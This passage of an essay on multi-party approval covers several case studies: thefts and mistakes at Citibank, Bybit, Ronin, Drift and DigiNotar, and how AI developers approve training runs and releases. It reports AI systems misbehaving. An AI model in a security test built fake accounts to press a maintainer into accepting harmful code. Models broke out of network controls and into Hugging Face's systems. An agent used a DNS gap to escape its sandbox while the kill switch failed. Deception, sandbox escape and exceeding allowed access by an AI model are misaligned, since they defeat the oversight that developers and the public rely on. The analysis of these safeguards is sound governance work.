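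To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams often kept to their own assignments, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. On average across the models, the gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 percentage points to 4 once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. But the analysis is correlational, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were versions of Claude, and two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic.

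The agents had no shares or careers to protect, and nine copies of one model probably reason more alike than nine managers do. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about people, but companies divide work in much the same way. A security team may confirm that nobody can steal the weights, and lawyers that the release is legal, without either group asking whether the model is safe to release. A panel could give one member the duty to examine the whole case before the others vote. The safety lead in the experiment could repair the software directly, so that member would also need real power, such as the right to order new tests or delay the release.

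## Incidents in which multi-party approval failed

Most participants in these experiments were playing for a few euros, but thieves have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars by defeating real approval systems. Honest staff have also sometimes defeated their own systems by accident. The table compares the number of approvals each system required with the number of people who independently judged the action that actually took place. A judgement counts as independent only if the person making it could have noticed something the others missed.

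| Case | Approval rule | Independent judgements of the real action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Smart cards to switch on the signing keys | None, because the keys were already on | At least 531 false certificates |
| Citibank, 2020 | Three people, who all had to agree | One, because all three had the same mistaken belief | About $500 million that lenders at first refused to return |
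| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | None, because one intruder used all five keys | About $622 million stolen |
| Bybit, 2025 | At least three signers | None, because their screens showed a different transaction | About $1.5 billion stolen |
| Drift, 2026 | 2-of-5 | Apparently none, because the signers did not know what they were signing | About $285 million stolen |

### Three approvals of one misunderstanding

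In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pass about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. Instead it sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

The trial court's February 2021 judgment explains how this happened. The easiest way to process the payment in the bank's loan software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. Under Citibank's "six-eye" rule for such payments, one contractor entered the details, a second checked them, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. The bank's manual required staff to enter the internal account in three fields, but they entered it in only one, which all three believed was enough.

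The software warned that money was about to leave the bank but did not state the amount. The staff expected the interest payment to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. They discovered the mistake the next day.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could. An appeal court overturned that decision in September 2022. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) explains that the debt was not yet due, and that the payment was unusual enough that the lenders should have suspected an error. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case. The settlement came 28 months after the transfer, although staff had noticed the mistake within a day.

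Citibank separated duties and required three people to approve the payment, and nobody was obviously dishonest or careless. A fourth colleague with the same training would probably have approved it too. Showing the approvers the total about to leave the bank would have helped more, because anyone who knew the loan would have seen that $900 million was wrong. People approving the release of an AI model should likewise see what will happen, such as who will be able to use the model and from what date, as well as the settings meant to produce that result.

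### A screen that showed the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its funds in a wallet controlled by several signers, each with a key stored offline. The wallet was a program on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain. It acted only on instructions with at least three signatures, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*.

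On 21 February 2025, the signers reviewed what looked like a routine transfer within the company. They used a web page run by Safe, which makes the wallet software, and approved the transaction on the hardware devices that held the keys. Attackers had changed the page's code so that it displayed the expected transfer but sent the devices a different instruction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

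The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that investigators traced the altered code to a Safe developer's computer. The attackers, a North Korean group known as Lazarus, had aimed the code specifically at Bybit's wallet. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, adds that the code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft, so a signer who went back to check the page would have found nothing wrong with it.

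The threshold worked as intended, and the right people signed with the right keys. However, the transaction they signed was different from the one they had reviewed, and ten signers looking at the same page could have made the same mistake.

The signers had one chance to notice, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analyst who said they approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices. Such checks are difficult because a device's small screen may show a complicated instruction as a string of characters that few people can interpret. A more practical safeguard would be a second program, from a different supplier and on a different computer, that reads the instruction before it is signed and describes its effect in plain words. If one of the required signers had used such a program and refused to sign, the others would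 not have had enough signatures.

The hash comparison at DNS root ceremonies gives similar protection, because an attacker would have to deceive both Verisign and the people in the room. If the approvers of an AI release all read the safety results on one internal dashboard, anyone who could alter the dashboard could obtain a unanimous vote. To prevent this, at least one approver could get the results directly from the people who ran the tests and compute the hash of the weights on a computer that the release team does not manage.

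### Nine keys and one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, players moved money in and out of it through a "bridge", and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. In theory, a thief would have had to break into several organisations.

Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), a post-mortem by the game company Sky Mavis, shows why one break-in was enough to defeat multi-party approval. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. Attackers tricked one of its employees, got into the company's systems and gained control of all four, which left them one short of the five signatures they needed.

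The fifth came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, a separate body associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, and the Axie DAO gave it permission to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, and the attackers used it to get the last signature.

On 23 March 2022 the attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the total at around $622 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not discover the theft for six days.

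Even without the old permission, the 5-of-9 rule would have been weaker than it appeared, because Sky Mavis's systems held four of the nine keys. An intruder in those systems would have needed only one more key, from any of the other five validators. If nine separate organisations had each held one key, an attacker would have had to break into five of them.

Sky Mavis responded partly by adding validators. It had 11 by the time of the post-mortem and aimed for 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. But adding validators does not make theft harder unless the threshold rises too. If Sky Mavis had kept four keys and the rule had stayed at five signatures, going from nine validators to 11 would have given a thief seven outside keys to try for instead of five. The company also said the rebuilt bridge would require a person's involvement in withdrawals of this size, which addresses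 the problem more directly.

An approval panel for AI models could have the same weakness. Suppose four of its nine members work for the developer, and an outside member once let the developer's staff sign routine forms in her name while she was on leave. A manager who controlled the four employees could reach a threshold of five by having staff sign in her name without asking her. Permission to sign for someone else should therefore expire on a fixed date, and the panel should count organisations as well as people.

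A far higher threshold failed in November 2026, when Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, lost about $12 million. Each signature was supposed to require 100 of its 150 validators. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* explains that each validator was meant to hold only part of the signing key, and that the system changed the key every three days. The thief's transaction nevertheless carried a valid signature. Chainflip has found out how the key leaked but has not published its findings. A hundred separate break-ins within three days seem unlikely, so the fault may have been in something the validators shared, such as their software.

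### Approvals collected in advance

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, let any two of the five members of its "Security Council" change how the platform worked. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two members' signatures to take over the platform and steal about $285 million.

Index.vn's *Drift Protocol says $285 million exploit was a six-month North Korean intelligence operation* summarises Drift's own post-mortem. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a conference. They had verifiable employment histories, and over six months they met team members in person in several countries. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the impostors helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. By then, a request from them would have seemed routine.

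At least two council members signed the harmful instructions before the day of the theft. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, attributed the signatures to phishing or misleading requests, in an analysis written before Drift published its full account. The law firm says the attackers had also run malicious code on the victims' devices, so it is hard to tell how much the attackers relied on deceiving the signers and how much on compromising their devices.

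Signed instructions on Solana, the blockchain that Drift uses, normally expire after about 90 seconds. The attackers used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, so they could collect the signatures first and decide later when to use them. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* describes a further mistake on 27 March, when Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new 2-of-5 arrangement with no waiting period. The old arrangement had typically delayed approved actions by 24 to 72 hours. With that delay, Drift's staff would have had at least a day to notice and cancel the takeover, if they were monitoring for one.

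Short expiry dates, like those on the DNS root's signatures, make it harder to store up approvals. An AI developer could make an approval lapse if the training run does not start within, say, a week. It could also tie the approval to one exact version of the plan, so that nobody can use it for a different run.

At both Bybit and Drift, the approvers signed transactions that gave the thieves control, and the thieves then made the huge payments without them. An AI developer also makes decisions that affect who controls later approvals, such as adding an approver, lowering the approval threshold or replacing the software that counts the signatures. These can look like routine administration, but a single bad one can defeat every later vote. They should require a higher threshold than an ordinary release and a waiting period during which any approver can object.

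### When the intruder reaches the signing system

The Dutch CA DigiNotar kept its signing keys in an HSM inside a physically secure room, and its staff used smart cards to activate them. An intruder got around these controls without stealing a card, according to an investigation by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) dates the first break-in to 17 June 2011, when the intruder took over web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network.

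The servers that issued certificates were on an inner network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. But the firewall between the networks had many exceptions, and the intruder moved through the office computers and reached the inner network on 1 July. CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise* reports that all the issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers under common administration. One administrator's password, which was not very strong, therefore gave access to all eight servers.

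The intruder still had to get the HSM to sign. Attempts on 2 July failed, but on 10 July the intruder issued a first false certificate, which was possible only if the relevant key was already switched on. DigiNotar could not provide records of when staff had used the cards, apart from one card that had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. Hoogstraaten and colleagues did find log entries showing that some servers had automatically produced lists of revoked certificates. A CA has to sign those lists, so the keys must have been on and available to any program on the server, including the intruder's.

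The number of people DigiNotar required to activate a key made little difference, because they approved an open-ended period of use and the intruder used the key during that period. DigiNotar could have prevented this by keeping keys switched off except when a person was present, but it would have issued certificates more slowly. A CA that issues certificates automatically can't do that with the key it uses all day, which is one reason to keep the root key on separate equipment.

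DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered Google's websites. For weeks, attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic intended for Google, almost all of it from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, a very rough guide to the number of victims because many users can share an address. The interception became public on 28 August, when somebody posted the certificate online, and DigiNotar later went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not reporting the attack immediately to its customers or the authorities.

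DigiNotar's logs did not help limit the damage, because the company kept most of them on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records. Investigators could treat a suspicious entry as a clue, but they could not conclude from a clean log that nothing had happened. They identified 531 false certificates and found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, which suggested that there might be more. The software might even have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers as real ones. Since nobody could tell which certificates to trust, the only safe response was to revoke them all, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong.

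A copy of the log on a separate system, run by people without access to the issuing servers, could have allowed a narrower response. Similarly, if an AI developer learned that someone had tampered with its approval system and it had no trustworthy record, it would have to doubt every recent approval and perhaps withdraw models whose approvals were genuine.

The largest theft on record, in October 2026, followed a similar pattern. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes how attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance without stealing its keys; Binance's own systems signed every transaction. The wallets involved paid customers' withdrawals around the clock with no human approver, so this was not a failure of multi-party approval. But as with DigiNotar's keys, whoever controlled the surrounding computers could use the wallets to sign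 at any time. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attackers had reached wallet engineers' devices, with help from a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools.

An AI developer's computing cluster could be exposed in the same way. If the approval panel simply instructs an administrator to start a large job, an intruder with the administrator's access can start one without the panel's approval. This is another reason to have the software that starts large jobs check the approvers' signatures, and no one person should be able to change that software.

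### Approvers who may not exist

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model proposed harmful code to a public software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The fake accounts could only voice support, because the maintainer decided whether to accept the code. But if the project had accepted any change that two accounts endorsed, the model could have supplied both endorsements.

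Separate accounts, like separate keys, may all belong to one person. A developer could therefore check each approver's identity in person and give each one a hardware device that signs only when somebody touches it. The touch makes it harder for an intruder, or an AI agent running on the approver's computer, to sign unnoticed. Existing approvers should also have to agree before anyone joins the list. Otherwise, one person could add enough fake approvers to form a majority.

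Drift's experience shows the limits of identity checks, because the people who cultivated its staff were real, appeared in person and had careers that Drift could verify. Such a check can establish that two approvers are different people, but not that they work for different parties.

Approvers could also be real people and still contribute only one judgement between them. If five executives each ask the same AI assistant to summarise a 300-page safety file and then follow its recommendation, all five approvals depend on a single reading of the file.

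### Refusals that seldom make the news

The maintainer in the fake-account incident recognised the code as malicious and refused it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the fake accounts did not change the decision. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for such files. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

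This is a documented case of an approver stopping harm, despite pressure on the maintainer from what looked like several people. But it became widely known only because the institute noticed unusual traffic from its own systems, investigated and published the result. Most refusals leave much less evidence, because a signer who declines an odd-looking request creates no transaction to analyse.

Failures of multi-party approval are easier to find than successes. The thefts from Ronin, Bybit and Drift were visible on public blockchains. Citibank's mistake led to a lawsuit, DigiNotar's led to a government inquiry, and the certificates wrongly issued at Symantec and Fina appeared in public logs. A collection of published incidents will therefore make multi-party approval look worse than it is.

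Suppose attackers target 200 wallets that need several signatures and steal from ten of them, and target another 200 that need only one signature and steal from 100. The extra signers would have prevented 90% of the thefts, but someone who read only about the ten multi-signature thefts would see a safeguard that failed every time. Nobody has the real figures, so the incidents can show how these systems fail but not how often.

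The five published cases also cover only some causes of failure. They involve outside attackers or honest mistakes, and in none did the approvers stand to gain from the harmful action. If a panel's members approved a dangerous product because their shares would rise, the case might never be published, since the panel's records would show that everyone followed the rules. The experiments with bribes and dice are better evidence about that danger, although their stakes were small.

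AI developers could reduce the first of these biases by publishing how many requests their approvers refused, sent back or changed. Staff could easily inflate a count alone by submitting a few requests they knew would be refused. A short description of each refusal, published once it no longer revealed the company's plans, would be harder to fake and more useful to other developers.

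## How AI developers approve training runs and releases today

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 give each of several senior leaders the power to refuse a training run, which makes this n-of-n approval. Unlike most keyholders at a CA, the leaders also have to judge whether the run is safe. The engineers who can copy a model's weights may not be the executives who approve its release.

### A veto for each leader

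The guidelines apply to frontier reinforcement learning runs. Before such a run starts or continues, the training team should write a safety case, which is a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. According to 卜, the case should explain how the team keeps training from rewarding bad behaviour, contains the model and monitors what it does. For example, the team might use AI agents to find exercises on which a model could score well by cheating, and repair them.

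A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. After that, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.

The dissenting report may do more good than giving another leader a veto. That leader would read the same safety case and could make the same mistake as the rest, whereas the report gives all of them an argument against the run before they vote. A dissenter who works for the same company may still miss the same problems as everyone else.

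The guidelines also hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable, in their performance reviews, for its safety case and the response to any incident. This gives the people who want the run a reason to take care, but it will have little effect if their performance reviews give more weight to a successful launch. The theory of shared incentives recommends rewarding reviewers for finding problems, which this provision does not do.

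OpenAI also wants unalterable transcripts of what AI agents did during training, testing and internal use, which investigators would need after an incident. These transcripts don't show who approved what, whereas a CA has to keep a record of approvals for every certificate request. An AI developer could also store its safety cases, dissenting reports and vetoes in unalterable form.

One provision resembles certificate revocation. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should pause every run that depends on that safety case.

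### How much of this was in force

In September OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It also said it was already introducing the recommendations internally and expected them to change over the following weeks. The veto was therefore a recommendation that OpenAI had begun to apply by the day of publication.

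By mid-November, OpenAI had agreed to show safety case documentation to Transluce, an outside research group, so some safety cases existed by then. The agreement doesn't show whether a leader has ever refused a run. The guidelines also leave out pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is understandable because models take far fewer actions at that stage, but by the end of pretraining a developer has already spent heavily and may be reluctant to stop.

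The guidelines followed a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned top executives months earlier, and that the executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Under the September guidelines, the same warning could be made in a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply to it.

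OpenAI said in August that, after the break-in, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest planned models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how the company tightened its networks and then assessed individual jobs before allowing them to resume. These were real and expensive refusals, but they came after an accident, so they are weak evidence of what the leaders would do with a worrying safety case when nothing had yet gone wrong.

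### Releases: a recommendation and then a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and proposed safeguards for a release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The company could go ahead with a release even if the group unanimously opposed it, although a committee of the board may reverse the decision.

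OpenAI had already separated testing from deciding before that version, and its testing team had no veto. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the original text, quotes OpenAI's plan for the team to run evaluations and write reports to inform the company's decisions.

OpenAI's rules are stricter for a training run than for a release. The head of safety alone can block a reinforcement-learning run, but the staff's advisers can only make recommendations about a release. Stricter rules for releases would seem more natural, since a bad release is harder to undo. The difference may exist because OpenAI wrote the training rule after the summer's incidents and the release rule before them. It may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

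日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, details the review process that OpenAI described in November. A model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to external release, only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

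OpenAI pays more attention to the start of internal use than most release policies do. At this stage, staff begin using the model for their ordinary work, so it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing internal use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitoring software could detect it if it did. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work to see how the new model would have behaved.

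The public can read many of the criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts the main dangers into three tiers. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. But OpenAI says its finding on whether a model has reached a tier reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. So, unlike with a CA's domain check, an outsider can know the criteria and still be unable to work out what the finding should have been.

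The framework requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Recording these conditions is good practice for any approver. If the justification for a release assumes that a filter blocks dangerous requests, and somebody defeats the filter, the company knows which approval to reopen.

### Stopping is easier than starting

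On 20 September 2026, an AI agent training on search tasks found a gap in the DNS settings of its isolated environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

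OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system meant to prevent such delays. A model in a research job must send a request to the company's servers for each new output, and the servers check each time whether the job still has permission to run. Once someone marks the job as stopped, the servers refuse its requests and the model produces nothing more. To save work, the servers store the result of each check for a short time, so a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

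The servers enforce the halt, so researchers do not have to build a stop button into their own programs. If Control Room itself breaks down, the servers refuse every request from a frontier research job. An intruder who disabled it would therefore stop the models rather than free them from control. DigiNotar's signing keys, by contrast, stayed active until somebody switched them off.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job, so the system cannot shorten an argument about whether to stop. Under the September guidelines, the job pauses automatically if an alert goes unanswered, which partly addresses this problem.

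Starting a run thus requires every reviewing leader to agree, while one alarm is enough to stop it. The difference makes sense because a false alarm wastes some computing time, but a dangerous run may do harm outside the company. This arrangement works only if restarting a run is as hard as starting it. If the engineer on duty can restart a run alone after an alarm halts it, that engineer can approve the run in its new circumstances without the leaders who first approved it.

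OpenAI could use the same check to enforce its starting rule. The servers already refuse jobs that somebody has stopped, and they could also refuse jobs that lack the leaders' signatures. The company describes Control Room as a way to track and stop jobs, and its starting rule still seems to depend on staff following procedure. Pretraining would probably need a separate control because it doesn't require the model to generate output.

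### Who can reach the weights

The rules on access to weights look much more like a CA's. OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for the weights of unreleased models, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logs. It doesn't say how many people must approve access.

In July 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for two-party control of all the systems that companies use to develop, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to a critical system. An engineer who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a reason and receive it for a limited time.

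The colleague in Anthropic's scheme has the fairly easy task of judging whether an engineer has a legitimate reason to be in a system that day. As with a CA's keyholders, this check does not address the larger decision, which here is whether the company should release the model. An engineer with a good reason to copy the weights to public servers may still be carrying out someone else's reckless decision.

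The two kinds of approval depend on each other. A leader can't enforce a veto over a release if an engineer can publish the model without the leader's approval.

### Sign-off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published policies on dangerous capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, traces such policies to a proposal it made in 2023. METR found that in three early policies, the developers all said they intended to explore outside accountability, for example through third parties or boards.

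Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff prepared one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether to deploy the model. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The two officials could ask for outside opinions but did not have to follow them. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

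Two approvers can provide separation of duties, but in 2025 both approvers, chief executive Dario Amodei and Responsible Scaling Officer Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic and so had large stakes in the company. The members of the trust had no shares, which makes them better placed to object, but under that version of the policy they received the decision without voting on it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, assigned approval to committees. When a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, staff drew up a response plan for an appropriate governance body to approve. The framework's examples of such bodies included the company's AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. It did not specify how many members had to agree, whether a single member could block a release, or whether the chair could overrule everyone else.

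OpenAI's September guidelines are clearer than either of these policies about who can say no. This is a modest advantage because it lets people see when someone has broken the rule.

### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new models before release. This is the best-known approval rule between two AI companies, and it failed because one of them could act without the board's approval.

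Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told a New York Times reporter in 2024 he had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He had also heard that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI replied to the article in general terms and said it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction supports his main claim.

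OpenAI's directors also learned of the test late. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

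These are two separate failures. The first was one of access, because Microsoft could run the model on its own computers, which did not check for the board's approval. If the board had held one of the keys needed to load the model, Microsoft's staff would have had to ask. The second was one of record-keeping. Directors should be able to learn whether a safety board approved something without requesting the paperwork, and a log of approvals that every director could read would have settled the question in minutes.

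The case also shows that a release can look minor to the people who make it. A limited test in one country may have seemed like engineering work, too minor to take to a board. A rule that requires approval for a "release" therefore has to set the number of users, inside or outside the company, at which a test counts as a release.

### Outside assessors without a vote

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Altman promised the same on 12 September 2026. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one of these principles, companies should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

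On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI.
- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
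- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors can receive saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. This access is useful because an evaluator who tests only the finished model could not learn how it behaved during training. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies.

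Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power and the workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

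Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those are the models whose release is still undecided, so readers of the public report cannot learn of problems with them before the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report and could act on the findings if they arrived before then.

Critics focused on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and if anybody else approaches its staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI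 had started the programme with credible partners, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that there was a process for obtaining official statements about things they had learned informally. That process matters to Apollo because it can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

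Outside assessors appear to have no vote on training runs or releases and no veto over them, a more basic limit that the debate about access mostly did not address. The terms that Transluce and Apollo have described let them investigate and report but do not include a vote, and OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work do not mention one. If Apollo concluded in January that a model was trying to undermine its controls, OpenAI's leaders would still decide what to do about it.

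The assessors are therefore like the witnesses at a DNS root ceremony, without the Crypto Officers' power to withhold a card. They can still have influence, because a company may not want to release a model that a respected outsider has called dangerous. That influence depends on the assessors publishing their findings, which OpenAI's rights over confidential material can delay or weaken.

### Who the approvers answer to

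The table compares the bodies by what they can do and who chooses them. The rows for Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their policies in 2025.

| Approver or reviewer | What it can do | Who employs or chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's senior leaders | Each can veto a frontier reinforcement-learning run, under the September guidelines | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends for or against a release | OpenAI's leadership |
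| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides on a release | OpenAI's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees decisions and can halt a release | The board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Investigate and report | Their own organisations, with OpenAI's approval of individual staff at Transluce |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide on safeguards and release | Anthropic |
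| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve the plan for a dangerous capability | Google |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Was supposed to review major models before release | Both companies |

Most of these approvers are employees of the company whose work they judge. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, as technology companies usually do, so the leaders with a veto are likely to gain if a model succeeds. This could make it hard for them to refuse approval, even if they are excellent judges.

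These leaders may not be independent of one another either. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, describes a reorganisation in which OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president, who reported to the chief research officer. In August 2026, a spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) named Saachi Jain as head of safety. If that reporting line still applies, the head of safety works under a research executive. The guidelines also give a veto to the head of research or a vice-president, so the head of safety might have to veto a run that the boss had already approved. Requiring each leader to record a decision before seeing the others' would help a little.

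Dismissal is the bluntest form of influence. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies from Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed a week earlier. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The three argued that conduct that had been normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could make the next author of a dissenting report more cautious.

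The company would benefit from a safeguard that CAs do not need. It could agree that, for a fixed period after a refusal, nobody may dismiss or reassign a reviewing leader, or anyone who wrote a dissenting report, without the board committee's consent. This rule would not protect a reviewer whose shares lose value because of a veto, but it would remove the quickest way to overturn a refusal, which is to replace the reviewer.

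The Safety and Security Committee is arguably the most independent of OpenAI's approvers, because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee. It can require OpenAI to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls safety and security "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring", and argues that the nonprofit must answer for the July break-in.

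This power is a full veto, since the company's managers cannot override it. But a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, whereas under an approval threshold nothing happens until enough people have said yes. A committee of part-time directors may never use its veto if it hears about a problem late, or from the managers who want the release. OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India only after it had happened. The committee should now have more than one source of information, because the September guidelines would let it read the safety cases for training runs and the embedded assessors can take concerns to it directly. Requiring the committee's signature before the most dangerous releases would turn its veto into an approval requirement.

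## What a signature on a model can prove

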